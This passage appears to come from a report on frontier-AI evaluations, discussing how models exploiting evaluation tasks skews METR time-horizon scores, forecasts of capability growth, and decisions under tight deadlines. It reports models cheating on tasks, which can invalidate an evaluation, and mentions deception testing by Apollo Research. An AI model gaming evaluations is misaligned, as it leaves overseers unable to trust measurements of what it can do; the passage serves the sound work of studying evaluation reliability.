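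A developer need not always act on the highest possible score. The estimate of more than 270 hours for Sol was far beyond what METR's suite can reliably measure, so it gave little reason to think Sol could automate AI research. When scores fall on both sides of a threshold, it is better to apply temporary controls while evaluators repair the affected tasks and rerun them. The developer can lift the controls if the new results are reassuring.

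### Forecasts and deadlines

An error in one score can grow when someone uses that score to forecast later models. If an evaluation underestimates a model's time horizon by a factor of *f*, and horizons double every *D* months, a forecast of when models will reach a given level will be late by *D* × log₂ *f* months. With a doubling time of four months, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shifts the forecast by about four months, and the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours for Sol shifts it by about a year and a half.

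The error is larger if newer models use exploits more than older ones, because the growth rate is then wrong as well. Suppose one model has a horizon of two hours whether exploits count as failures or successes. Its successor, released six months later, has a horizon of four hours if exploits count as failures and eight hours if they count as successes. The horizon then doubles every six months under the first rule and every three months under the second. Forecasts for a year after the successor's release would be 16 hours and 128 hours, an eightfold difference instead of a twofold one.

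Evaluators often don't have time to resolve such differences, so AISI worries about pressure to publish quickly. It adds that cheating can, at worst, invalidate an evaluation entirely, and cites METR's evaluation of Sol as an example.

METR's schedule for evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was already tight. It received its first version of the model on 4 November 2025 and learned on 11 November which version was final. On 12 November it heard that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to evaluate Astra. It found few cases of misbehaviour but said this was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had so little time.

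A short deadline also affects which scoring rule evaluators use. They can mark an exploited run as a failure in minutes, while repairing the task and rerunning it may take days. They are therefore likely to choose the rule that most understates what a model can do, and to have little time to measure the size of the error.
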